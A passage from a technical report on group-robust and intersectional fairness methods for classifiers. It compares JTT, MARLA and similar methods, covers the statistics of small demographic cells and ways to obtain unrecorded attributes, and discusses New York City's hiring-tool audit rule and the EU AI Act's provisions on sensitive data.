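2. List the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second classifier on data in which each listed example appears λ times and every other example appears once.

JTT stops training its first network early because a network that trains for long enough may fit every training example, leaving the list of errors empty. After a short time, the network has often learned the shortcut but not the exceptions. JTT makes its list once, whereas CVaR-DRO finds the examples with the highest loss in every batch.

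On Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over ERM and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. It closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. But Liu and colleagues chose λ, the stopping point and other settings to maximize worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels.

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) keeps the first network and retrains only its last layer, giving more weight to examples on which the network performed poorly. AFR is much faster than JTT. Gourabathina and colleagues measured training times on CelebA of 158 minutes for ERM, 169 for AFR (including the first network), and 480 for JTT.

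### How MARLA corrects a trained classifier

Gourabathina and colleagues propose MARLA (Misclassification Aware Rank-Limited Adaptation), which also changes only the last layer and restricts the change to a few directions in the network's features. They train an ordinary classifier on 80% of the training data and use the other 20% to correct it.

Each example in that 20% gets a weight based on p, the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label:

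weight proportional to exp(γ × (1 − p))

The setting γ controls how strongly the weights favour examples the model handles badly. With γ = 5, an example with p = 0.2 has a weight proportional to exp(4), and one with p = 0.9 has a weight proportional to exp(0.5). The first weight is therefore exp(3.5), or about 33, times the second.

The next step looks for directions in which the heavily weighted examples vary. Write zᵢ for the list of features that the last layer receives for example i, μᵢ for the example's weight after rescaling so that all the weights sum to one, and z̄ for the weighted average of the features. The weighted covariance matrix is:

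Σ = sum over i of μᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ

The leading eigenvectors of this matrix are the directions along which the weighted examples are most spread out. MARLA keeps the first k of them.

The weights can change which direction leads. Suppose 90 well-classified examples (p = 0.9) vary only along feature A, and 10 badly classified ones (p = 0.2) vary only along feature B. Each set has a variance of 4 along its feature, and both have the same average. Without weights, the overall variance is 3.6 along A and 0.4 along B, so A is the leading direction. With γ = 5, the 10 badly classified examples have 79% of the total weight. The variance is then about 0.9 along A and 3.1 along B, so B is the leading direction.

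Finally, MARLA adds a correction to the classifier's outputs, which are the scores it gives each class before converting them to probabilities:

new outputs = old outputs + Aᵀ Vᵀ z

V contains the k directions, so Vᵀz is the example's position along them. MARLA trains only the matrix A (unrelated to feature A above), which has one number for each pair of direction and class. A starts at zero, so the original classifier is unchanged at first, and training then adjusts A to reduce the weighted loss. The GRACE classifier, which predicts deaths among heart patients, has 256 features and two classes. Retraining all the weights of its last layer would change 512 numbers, while MARLA with k = 4 changes only 8.

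The developers consider values of k for which the chosen directions cover 50% to 90% of the weighted variance. The useful range of γ depends heavily on the data. It was roughly 1 to 8 for images but 500 to 5,000 for text, where most values of 1 − p are close together.

Gourabathina and colleagues argue that a few extreme examples cannot dominate, because 1 − p never exceeds 1. That holds for small γ, but at γ = 500 an example with p = 0.01 weighs about 148 times as much as one with p = 0.02, so a handful of confident mistakes could account for nearly all the weight.

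### Results with no knowledge of the groups

In the main test, the developers had no information about groups and chose settings by worst-class accuracy. The table gives worst-group accuracy as a percentage. Diverse Prototypical Ensembles (DPE) replaces the last layer with a varied set of classifiers that compare each example with learned prototypes.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | CheXpert | GRACE | MIMIC-IV |
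|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 57.6 | 63.2 | 66.4 | 41.7 | 93.3 | 72.1 |
| CVaR-DRO | 75.5 | 60.2 | 62.9 | 48.2 | 50.2 | 88.7 | 38.3 |
| JTT | 71.2 | 48.3 | 51.0 | 65.1 | 60.4 | 67.2 | 72.1 |
| AFR | – | – | – | – | – | 52.7 | 74.2 |
| DPE | 91.0 | 81.9 | 69.9 | 69.3 | – | – | – |
| MARLA | 90.1 | 82.8 | 71.6 | 69.7 | 75.3 | 94.2 | 78.2 |

MARLA had the highest score on five of the seven datasets and was within 0.9 points of the highest on the other two. Its lead over ERM was large on the image datasets, but its lead over DPE was at most 1.7 points. On CheXpert it did about as well as methods that only balance the labels, which fits the earlier evidence that a rare label causes most of the errors there.

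JTT and AFR appear to fail badly on GRACE, but these scores are as hard to interpret as the earlier ones on this dataset, because the groups ignore the label. A second set of results from Gourabathina and colleagues is more informative:

| Method | Deaths identified | Worst of four groups (age and sex) | Worst group when also divided by label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.3% | 92.5% | 1.3% |
| JTT | 2.3% | 92.5% | 1.3% |
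| AFR | 33.0% | 61.0% | 19.9% |
| MARLA | 78.1% | 81.6% | 72.2% |

By these figures, AFR still did badly, JTT was no better than ERM, and MARLA did far better than its 0.9-point lead in the first table suggests. On MIMIC-IV, when the groups are divided by label, worst-group accuracy rises from 36.2% with ERM to 47.1% with MARLA, but MARLA still misclassifies more than half of its worst group.

The sizes of these gains are uncertain because the two sets of results disagree. On the four GRACE groups, MARLA scores 94.2% in one set and 81.6% in the other, while JTT scores 67.2% and 92.5% respectively. MARLA's additional results also contain errors. Its accuracy on GRACE is 78.1% for patients who died and 91.3% for survivors, which average 84.7%, but the paper lists the average as 77.1%. On MIMIC-IV, the paper lists a worst-group accuracy of 63.2%, but this cannot be higher than the overall accuracy,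 which its other figures imply is about 61.6%.

### Whether the directions matter

To test whether the weights find useful directions, Gourabathina and colleagues kept everything else the same and replaced MARLA's directions with others. One alternative was the leading directions of the unweighted features, and another was random directions. These are the worst-group accuracies in per cent:

| Directions | Waterbirds | CivilComments | GRACE | MIMIC-IV |
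|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by error (MARLA) | 90.1 | 71.6 | 94.2 | 78.2 |
| Unweighted | 76.6 | 54.2 | 91.2 | 76.9 |
| Random | 64.7 | 60.1 | 91.1 | 77.0 |

The weighted directions were much better on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On MIMIC-IV, random directions gave most of the improvement over ERM, so most of that gain comes from something other than the choice of directions.

Limiting the correction to a few directions also helped. When the researchers let the whole last layer change, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.1% to 82.0% on Waterbirds and from 75.3% to 56.4% on CheXpert. This is likely because an unrestricted correction can overfit the small adaptation set.

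They also checked which groups received extra weight. The group with the highest error rate got 12.7 times its proportional share on Waterbirds, 4.1 times on MIMIC-IV, 2.3 times on CivilComments and 1.2 times on GRACE. Error rates and weights were closely correlated across groups, but this is weak evidence for the method because the formula is designed to give more weight to misclassified examples.

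One experiment used artificial data with one large group and one, four or eight small ones, each of which required a different feature to classify. With one small group, a correction with a single direction raised worst-group accuracy from about 50% to 80%. With four or eight, accuracy kept improving until the correction had as many directions as there were small groups. A classifier that fails on several intersections for different reasons would therefore need a correction with more directions. The setup favoured MARLA because the first model had trained only on the large group, so its low confidence was an unusually clear sign that an example belonged to a small group.

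MARLA also did well in the experiment with opposed shortcuts, where group DRO reduced accuracy on the unknown group. MARLA's average accuracy on that group was higher than ERM's in ten of the twelve settings, though often by less than the variation between runs. In both exceptions, the unknown group was a tenth as large as each known group. This suggests that very small groups may produce too few errors to affect the correction.

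### When mistakes come from something else

A wrong label looks like a mistake by the classifier. If a random tenth of the X-ray labels were wrong, about 922 of the classifier's 9,224 correct diagnoses would look like errors, and a total of about 1,621 patients would appear to be misclassified. Black women's share of the apparent mistakes would fall from 31% to 17%. More than half of the extra weight would go to patients whom the classifier had diagnosed correctly, which would train the next model to misdiagnose them.

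The model also makes some mistakes because the cases are hard. An illness may be barely visible on the X-ray of a patient from any group, and giving that image more weight in training cannot add information it lacks.

One way to deal with wrong labels is to correct them first by comparing each example with similar ones, as in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024). *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* finds that this works less well when the wrong labels are concentrated in minority subgroups. That could easily happen in medicine if doctors overlook an illness more often in Black women and the training labels include their mistakes.

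The optimal transport method gives more weight to training examples that fit a reference set well, and does not use losses. Developers build the reference set from validation examples with group labels, giving extra weight to rare groups. They then calculate how to move the training examples' features onto those of reference examples with the same class label while changing them as little as possible. A mislabelled example usually fits badly because it does not resemble the class it is labelled as.

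*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), or GSR, also starts from a small set of examples with group labels, and weights the remaining data by their estimated effect on performance on that set. Its worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers corrupted up to 40% of the class labels in the data it reweights. But the X-ray developers could not use this method or optimal transport to target Black women, because they have no examples labelled by sex.

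MARLA also cannot use signs of illness that the network never learned to detect, because it corrects only the last layer. If the network gives an ill patient and a healthy patient identical features, no last layer can tell them apart.

The 2023 benchmark by Yang and colleagues suggests when this limit matters. They retrained last layers on balanced data and averaged the change in worst-group accuracy across datasets with the same main problem. Worst-group accuracy rose by 8.1 points where the problem was a shortcut and by 11.9 where it was a rare class. It did not change where some attribute values were rare, and it fell by 0.4 where the test contained attribute values absent from training. For rare attribute values, balancing the data while the network learned its features raised worst-group accuracy by 1.1 points.

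*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) makes the same criticism of last-layer retraining and instead adds two penalties while the network learns its features. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 89.0% with neither penalty and about 91% with either one alone, so most of the method's advantage over ERM there comes from other parts of its training.

### What a method without groups has to assume

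Jain and colleagues point out that if there is no restriction on the groups, a classifier's mistakes could form a group with zero accuracy. Better training does not solve this problem, because any remaining mistakes could form a new group.

Every method in this section avoids this result by assuming something about the groups that matter. CVaR-DRO assumes a minimum size. MARLA assumes that the important errors lie along a few directions in the features. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* assumes that a simple rule can describe each group. This also helps with wrong labels, because a simple rule can't pick out randomly mislabelled examples without memorizing them one by one. The method clearly outperformed JTT on Waterbirds and CelebA with random label errors added.

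Jain and colleagues assume that predictions for a real subgroup depend on different training examples from predictions for everyone else. Their method, Auto-D3M, estimates how much each training example helps or harms each validation prediction. Within each class, it finds the main direction in which these estimates vary and uses it to divide the validation examples into two artificial groups. It then removes the training examples that most harm the groups with high losses and retrains the model. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. CelebA appears twice because one task is to recognize blond hair and the other is to classify faces as old or young.

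| Method | CelebA, age | CelebA, hair | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| Auto-D3M, no group labels | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| D3M, group labels in validation | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |

Group labels made a difference of about 6 points on two tasks and almost none on the others. This is good evidence that real subgroups often have enough structure to be found. However, the method takes a lot of compute, because the researchers trained 100 models, each on half of the data, to estimate the effects.

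*Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* assumes that recorded attributes help reveal the relevant groups. One network uses these attributes to divide people into overlapping groups, and separate networks make predictions for each group from the other features. Training minimizes a mixture of the average loss and the highest loss among the learned groups. The method can find combinations of recorded attributes that nobody listed in advance. The tests covered only the prediction of continuous quantities, not classification.

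### Choosing a model without group labels

Liu and colleagues found group labels essential for tuning JTT. The next table shows worst-group accuracy, in per cent, when researchers chose settings by worst-class accuracy and when they used group labels:

| Method | Used to choose the model | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | Worst class | 71.2 | 48.3 | 51.0 | 65.1 |
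| JTT | Groups | 86.7 | 81.1 | 69.3 | 72.6 |
| CVaR-DRO | Worst class | 75.5 | 60.2 | 62.9 | 48.2 |
| CVaR-DRO | Groups | 75.5 | 62.2 | 68.7 | 63.0 |
| MARLA | Worst class | 90.1 | 82.8 | 71.6 | 69.7 |
| MARLA | Groups | 90.7 | 85.0 | 72.9 | 69.6 |

JTT lost between 7 and 33 points without group labels. Part of this gap may come from differences in implementation, because its higher scores come from the original paper and its lower ones from a later benchmark. CVaR-DRO lost between 0 and 15 points, and both of its rows come from reproductions of that benchmark. MARLA lost at most 2.2 points.

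MARLA's stability may come partly from how few settings the researchers compared. On Waterbirds, they tried only two values of γ (7.5 and 8.5) and three of k. They say developers can choose such ranges using only the classifier's predictions and features, and they found that accuracy changed by no more than 2 to 3 points across the values of γ they tested. Developers with a new dataset would still have to find the right range, which differs between datasets by a factor of more than a thousand.

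Worst-class accuracy remains a good default. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, it came within 1.8 points of the ideal choice on average, while the next best rules trailed by 2.7 points. These included balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on each class, and the smallest difference in accuracy between classes.

Choosing settings by worst-class accuracy can, however, lower the score on a test whose groups are defined without the label. On MIMIC-IV, the method from *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) scored 77.2% when Gourabathina and colleagues chose settings by accuracy on race groups, but 57.6% when they used worst-class accuracy. As on GRACE, some of that drop may occur because the model catches more of the rare outcomes but also raises more false alarms.

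Developers can also infer substitute groups for validation, but poor substitutes make model selection unreliable. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested this on the Follicles dataset, using shortcut labels from an automatic method. The validation scores had no meaningful relationship with the test scores. Even with true labels, model selection was fragile because there were few minority examples. Comparing fewer settings reduced the chance of picking a model that happened to fit those few examples.

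*NeuronTune* (2025) addresses the stricter setting in which no group labels are available. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) do the same in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*. They first train a network on the images without using labels (self-supervised learning). They then train a deliberately simple linear classifier on the network's features to predict the class, expecting it to rely on the shortcut. They use its predictions in place of the missing attribute, so each combination of true and predicted class forms a validation group.

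The substitute works only if the simple classifier makes mistakes. If it fits the data perfectly, its predictions match the labels and the groups are the same as the classes. An ordinary supervised network is more likely to fit the data perfectly. On a version of the image dataset CIFAR-10 with artificial shortcuts, the correlation between validation and test scores was 0.82 with self-supervised features and 0.69 with a supervised network.

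The method also uses the simple classifier's predictions to train the final network. During training, it adds an offset to the network's output for each label, based on how common that label is among images with the same prediction from the simple classifier. The offset already accounts for the shortcut, so the network gains less by learning it. The method removes the offset at test time. It uses no group labels at any stage, and its worst-group accuracy was 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% for ERM.

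### Combinations that never occur in training

All reweighting methods need examples to reweight. If a combination of attributes never occurs in the training data, group DRO has no loss to measure for it and JTT has no errors to identify.

Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this with photographs of a robotic arm holding a coloured object. The task was to recognize the object's shape. Every shape and every colour occurred in training, but each shape came in only two to five of the six colours. The test used all combinations equally often. The table gives average accuracy over the combinations in per cent:

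| Colours per shape in training | Combinations seen | ERM | Group DRO | JTT | Tsirigotis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3 | 31.9 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 59.6 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 47.7 | 46.0 | 48.9 | 80.5 |
| 4 | 66.7 | 71.9 | 69.7 | 67.8 | 91.1 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 98.1 |

Neither group DRO nor JTT clearly improved on ERM in any row. All three were about as accurate as a classifier that is right on every combination it has seen and wrong on all the others. With three colours per shape, the new method was 80.5% accurate. The half of the images with seen combinations could contribute at most 50 of those points, so the method must have been right on at least 61% of the images with unseen combinations.

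The researchers credit this improvement to self-supervised pretraining, not to the correction for the shortcut. Accuracy was much higher still when they replaced the simple classifier's predictions with the true colours, so those predictions were a poor substitute for colour. Group DRO might also do better if it started from the same pretrained network.

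## Testing and deploying with incomplete demographic records

However developers train a classifier, they still have to test how well it works for combinations of attributes. This is hard even with complete records, because many combinations contain too few people to measure performance reliably. The X-ray developers also need some way to learn their patients' sex before they can test performance by sex.

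### Why small cells are hard to measure

A cell is one full combination of attribute values, such as white women over 60. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 cells, so the 33,419 test images in one version of CheXpert would average about 33 per cell. Real populations are uneven, so some cells are much smaller than average. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) counts the people per cell in the Adult income dataset. The smallest cell has 9,216 people when the data is divided by gender alone, 963 when nationality (US or other) is added, and 5 when race is added too.

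A perfect score in a small cell is weak evidence of a low error rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors among 20 people is (1 − p)²⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 14%, so seeing no errors among 20 people rules out only error rates above about 14%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 5% takes 59 people without an error, and ruling out rates above 1% takes 299. Underdiagnosis rates are calculated only from ill patients, and finding 20 of them may mean testing several hundred people.

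The 14% limit applies to a single cell that the developers picked in advance. If they want 95% confidence in the limits for all 1,024 cells at once, the simplest correction divides the remaining 5% by the number of cells. Finding no errors among 20 people then rules out only error rates above 39%.

Noise also makes the worst cell look worse than it is. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate in each of 100 cells, and the test has 50 people per cell. The average cell will have 5 mistakes, but the worst will typically have about 11, for a measured accuracy of 78%. Developers who reported 78% as the worst-group accuracy would be reporting a 12-point gap that does not exist. They can avoid this by using half of the test data to find the worst cell and the other half to measure its accuracy, although the estimates from each half will be noisier.

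### Borrowing strength from related cells

Statisticians reduce this noise by letting related cells inform one another. The simplest method adds a few imaginary people to every cell:

estimated error rate = (errors + α) / (people + 2α)

With α = 1, the estimated error rate for 20 people with no errors is 1/22, or 4.5%. Smoothing avoids the infinite ratios that come from dividing by a rate of zero, but in very small cells the estimate depends largely on the choice of α. For two people with no errors, it is 25% with α = 1 and 4.5% with α = 0.1. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, warn that with many attributes a smoothed measure can depend almost entirely on α.

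A regression borrows more. With an additive one, like the baseline of Rahul and colleagues, results for Black men and white women help to estimate the rate for Black women. The drawback is that it assumes there is no interaction. Fitting an additive logistic regression to the invented X-ray table gives these error rates:

| Group | True error rate | Regression estimate |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 5% | 3.6% |
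| White women | 6% | 7.4% |
| Black men | 8% | 12.5% |
| Black women | 30% | 23.2% |

The regression reproduces the total errors for each race and each sex exactly, but it attributes some of Black women's errors to Black men and white women. As a result, the estimated gap between Black women and Black men is 11 points, when the actual gap is 22. More data would not help, because the model cannot represent the interaction between race and sex.

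Foulds and colleagues propose a compromise, hierarchical logistic regression. It starts from the additive prediction but lets each cell depart from it:

log-odds of the cell's rate ~ Normal(additive prediction, σ)

The model estimates σ, the typical size of the departures from the additive prediction, from the data. The more people a cell has, the further its estimate can move from that prediction. Suppose σ is 0.3 and the additive prediction for Black women is 23.2%. If the classifier makes errors on 12 of 40 Black women in a test, a rate of 30%, the estimate is about 26%. If it makes errors on 240 of 800, the same rate, the estimate is about 29.5%.

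To test the methods, Foulds and colleagues estimated unfairness from 1% of a dataset and compared the result with an estimate from the full dataset. Their measure, like Molina and Loiseau's, is the logarithm of the largest ratio between two cells' rates. The table gives the average distance between the two estimates. The methods below the first row use Bayesian estimates, which average over the parameter values that fit the data.

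| Method | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 2.105 | 0.541 |
| Smoothed counts | 0.740 | 0.485 |
| Additive logistic regression | 0.572 | 0.208 |
| Hierarchical logistic regression | 0.341 | 0.393 |
| Neural network | 2.210 | 0.884 |

On the Adult dataset, raw counts were off by a factor of about 8 and the hierarchical model by a factor of about 1.4. The neural network, though more flexible, did no better than raw counts. The reference values were the median of all the models' estimates from the full data, so a method could score better partly by agreeing with the others. In a separate test on held-out data, the hierarchical model was never the most accurate, but it was the only one to beat both raw and smoothed counts every time.

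*Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues, 2019) objects that the hierarchical model needs careful tuning and more computation. Besides smoothing, it suggests the bootstrap, which recalculates the measure on many random resamples of the data, and a simpler Bayesian model that gives a range of plausible values. But if a cell has no errors, every bootstrap resample of it has none either, so its raw error rate appears perfectly certain.

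Developers who smooth their estimates should publish the raw counts next to them. Smoothing with a regression pulls results towards "no interaction", so an interaction that remains after smoothing is fairly convincing. If no interaction appears in a small cell, the cell may just have too little data to show one.

### Learning about an attribute that nobody recorded

None of these models can estimate an effect of sex if the records omit it. The most reliable solution is to ask a random sample of patients their sex, with their consent. The X-ray developers know their patients' race, so they can draw the sample from Black patients alone. About 250 Black patients would include 100 women, whereas a sample of all patients would need 1,250 people to include 100 Black women. With 100 women and an error rate of 30%, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. To measure underdiagnosis,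 the developers would draw the sample from ill Black patients only.

Some patients will refuse, and they may differ from those who agree. The developers can calculate how much the refusals could change the measured error rate, since they usually know whether the classifier was right about the people who refused. Suppose 200 of the 250 answer, 80 of them are women, and the classifier was wrong about 24 of those women, or 30%. It was also wrong about 8 of the 50 who refused. If those 8 are all women and the other 42 are men, the error rate for women is 32/88, or 36%. If the 8 are all men and the other 42 are women, it is 24/122, or 20%. The error rate for women in the sample is therefore between 20% and 36%, before allowing for sampling error.

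A proxy is cheaper. First names predict sex, and surnames combined with addresses predict race. A second classifier could also predict sex from the X-rays themselves. The effect of a proxy's mistakes depends on who it gets wrong. The next table covers the 2,000 Black patients in the invented example, with a proxy that mislabels 10% of each sex:

| How the developers assign sex | Error rate, "women" | Error rate, "men" | Gap |
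|---|---|---|---|
| True records | 30.0% | 8.0% | 22.0 points |
| Proxy, mistakes at random | 26.9% | 9.5% | 17.3 points |
| Proxy, all mislabelled women are misdiagnosed | 20.2% | 14.3% | 5.8 points |

In the first proxy row, the developers could recover the true gap if they knew how often the proxy is wrong. In the second, that would not be enough, because the proxy and the classifier fail on the same women. A proxy based on the X-ray is more likely to have this problem, since a poor image could mislead both models. A proxy based on names can be wrong because many names are common to both sexes, and one based on addresses can misidentify the race of a Black patient in a mostly white neighbourhood, whose medical care may also be unusual.

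Developers can also combine datasets that each have part of the information. For example, combining the hospital's results by race with the share of women among Black patients from another source gives the mixture bound's upper limit of 42% on Black women's error rate. Another recorded variable can narrow the range if it strongly predicts sex. Suppose 750 of the Black patients come from departments where 720 of them are women, and the classifier makes 210 mistakes on these patients. It makes the other 126 mistakes on the remaining 1,250 Black patients, of whom 80 are women. In the first group, at least 180 of the mistakes must be on women, because only 30 of the patients are men, and all 210 could be. In the second group, at most 80 of the mistakes can be on women. Black women's error rate is therefore between 180/800 and 290/800, or 22.5% and about 36%.

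| Source | Main cost | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample with consent | Staff time, and a request to each patient | An error rate with a known margin, wider if many refuse |
| Proxy | Little money, but it creates guesses about people who did not disclose | A rough gap, if a sample with true records confirms the proxy's errors |
| Combined datasets | Access to suitable statistics | A range that certainly contains the rate, if the statistics describe the same patients |

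The sample would give the X-ray developers the most useful information for the effort. With a few hundred answers, they could measure the rate for Black women directly and check whether a proxy is good enough to use on everyone else.

### New York City's rule on hiring tools

New York City already requires bias tests on combinations of demographic attributes for software that screens job applicants or employees seeking promotion. The requirement comes from Local Law 144 of 2021, which the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes as the first of its kind in the United States. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set out the calculations in a rule that took effect on July 5, 2023,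 according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

The central measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a category / selection rate of the most selected category

DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires auditors to calculate impact ratios separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If a tool gives scores, auditors base the ratios on the share of each category that scores above the median. The rule sets no minimum ratio, although US employment guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

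The rule's first worked example has 2,571 applicants in 14 combinations of sex and race. The lowest ratio is 0.979 by sex, 0.84 by race, and 0.789 for the combinations. The 0.789 is for Native American women, and the tool selected 7 of the 17 in the example. If it had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90. A 95% confidence interval for their selection rate runs from about 18% to 67%, so the data are consistent with both severe discrimination and favourable treatment.

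An auditor could leave this ratio out, because the rule allows this for any category with less than 2% of the data, provided the summary includes the reason and the category's size and selection rate. In the example, three of the 14 combinations are below 2%, and without them every ratio is above 0.8.

However, a fixed percentage is a poor guide to reliability. The rule's second example has only 168 people, so 2% is about three people, and even a combination with four people is included. In an audit of 200,000 applicants, an auditor could omit a group of 3,900. A minimum number of people would separate reliable ratios from unreliable ones much better.

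Comparing everyone with the highest category adds to the noise, because the highest rate may also be due to chance. The most alarming figure in the second example, a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, is about what chance alone would produce. If a tool had the same true rate of 50% for each of 14 combinations, with 12 people in each, the highest measured rate would typically be about 75% and the lowest about 25%, for a ratio of about a third.

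The first example also contains a mistake, because its figures violate the mixture identity. It lists a 50% selection rate for Hispanic applicants but 43.9% for Hispanic men and 43.2% for Hispanic women, and a group's rate cannot be higher than the rates of both its subgroups. Recalculated from the counts for men and women, the Hispanic ratio is 0.84, not the 0.97 in the table. Auditors can run the same check on any published summary that includes combinations of attributes.

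The rule requires the summary to state how many people had an unknown sex or race (250 in the first example, or 9% of everyone the tool assessed), but it does not require auditors to estimate how the tool treated them. If an employer has too little data, the rule lets it rely on test data or, with some restrictions, on an audit that pools data from several employers. The calculations cover only selection rates, so a tool could have perfect ratios and still make many more mistakes about one combination of sex and race than another.

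Employers may soon face closer scrutiny. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects DCWP to be more aggressive in its enforcement generally, after increases in the agency's funding and staff.

### The European Union's rule on sensitive data

The EU's AI Act gives developers a legal basis for using sensitive data to look for bias, but it does not prescribe a calculation like New York's. This legal basis was originally in Article 10(5), which covered only providers of "high-risk" systems, meaning the companies or bodies that develop them or have them developed. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025) examines that provision as a conflict between non-discrimination law and data protection law.

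The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, deleted Article 10(5) and replaced it with a broader Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may still process sensitive data "to the extent strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias. The new article extends this to organizations that use high-risk systems, such as hospitals, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. It attaches the same conditions in every case:

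- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and strong security measures, including pseudonyms, protect the data.
- Only authorized people have access, and the organization documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or can access them.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
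- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data were not enough.

Article 4a only gives the newly covered organizations a permission; it does not require them to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty under the rest of Article 10, but the amendments postponed it to December 2, 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as hiring tools, and to August 2, 2028 for those that are high-risk because of product safety law. The later date would normally apply to an X-ray classifier that needs outside certification as a medical device. Němeček and colleagues point out that the Act leaves the definition of bias vague, so a provider has to decide for itself which combinations to test.

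Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) takes its list of sensitive data from the EU's general data protection law. The list includes racial or ethnic origin and health, but not sex or age. For the X-ray developers, race is therefore more sensitive than sex, although a patient's sex linked to an X-ray is still part of a medical file and covered by data protection law.

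Two of the conditions affect how a hospital that relies on Article 4a could run a test. The ban on access by others seems to prevent it from giving patients' records to an outside auditor or pooling them with another hospital's. Hospitals could exchange counts for each cell instead. The duty to delete means a later check may need a new sample. Explicit consent is a separate legal basis under data protection law, so a sample of volunteers would not necessarily depend on Article 4a.

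### The privacy case against collection, and the reply

Opponents of collecting more demographic data argue that it endangers the people it is supposed to help. Records of race or sexual orientation can leak, and an organization that collected them to test for bias may later use them for something else. Testing on combinations adds another risk. If one cell of a published table contains a single Native American woman over 80, the table may reveal her diagnosis to anyone who knows she was a patient.

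Europe's data protection authorities raised similar concerns while the EU was drafting Article 4a. In a joint opinion of January 2026, they recommended that the use of sensitive data to counter bias remain limited to what is strictly necessary, with a clear scope and strong safeguards, according to the National Law Review. Mondaq reports that they supported making the AI Act easier to apply but said this should not weaken protection for personal data. The final text requires strict necessity in all cases.

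The reply is that discrimination also violates people's rights, and it has to be found before anyone can correct it. The European Union gives this reason in the preamble to its regulation, which calls detecting and correcting bias a substantial public interest. Keeping an attribute out of the data also doesn't make a classifier treat people equally. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) notes that a model can still treat groups differently through features that correlate with the missing attribute. For example, X-ray models can encode sex without any labels for it.

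The case for collecting sensitive data is much stronger for testing than for training. A test requires the sex of only a few hundred patients, for a limited time, and the error rate for Black women can't be measured precisely without it. Training group DRO on sex requires a record for every patient in the training data. On CheXpert, training with complete labels for race and sex had no measurable benefit over balancing the diagnoses. Developers who want to collect sensitive data about every patient should therefore first show that methods without those data leave a performance gap between groups.

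### How finely to divide people

People who agree that combinations of attributes matter still disagree about how finely to divide groups. Wu and colleagues list the rapid growth in the number of subgroups among the main criticisms of fairness rules that compare groups. A survey with 6 categories of religion, 7 of race and 20 of country of origin would have 840 combinations, and equalizing error rates across all of them is impractical. Wu and colleagues would allow differences within a small tolerance, such as 5 points, rather than require exact equality, and they argue for narrow definitions that fit the case at hand.

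A tolerance makes the requirement easier to satisfy but doesn't reduce the noise in measured error rates. If two cells of 20 people both have a true error rate of 20%, their measured rates will differ by more than 5 points over half the time. Developers would then be correcting differences caused by chance.

Foulds and colleagues start from the opposite principle, arguing that fairness has to hold at every intersection because racism, sexism and other disadvantages interlock. Their measure gives small groups the same protection as large ones. In their experiments, however, they merged Native Americans with "other" in the census data because both categories had so few people. They say keeping the categories separate would probably have made their methods more useful.

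Němeček and colleagues accept the criticism that ignoring subgroups with little data is a real failing of statistical approaches, but they see value in checking every subgroup that has enough. They search for the worst subgroup with mixed-integer optimization rather than testing each one separately. This technique can guarantee the best answer among a huge number of discrete choices, although it may take very long. They maximize the size-weighted score from Kearns and colleagues.

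They also prove that this search finds the same subgroup as a more intuitive one, which looks for the largest difference between a subgroup's share of the accepted people and its share of the rejected:

difference in shares = score / (acceptance rate × rejection rate)

In the gerrymandering example, Black men have a score of 0.125 and the classifier accepts half of everyone, so the difference is 0.125/0.25 = 0.5. This matches the actual shares, since Black men are half of the accepted people and none of the rejected.

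The same search can guide training. Each time the optimizer produces a classifier, the search finds the subgroup it treats worst and, if the gap is too large, adds a constraint for that subgroup alone. Fewer than ten constraints were often enough, so training can be practical even with many possible subgroups. But the score gives little weight to tiny subgroups, and the search can use only recorded attributes.

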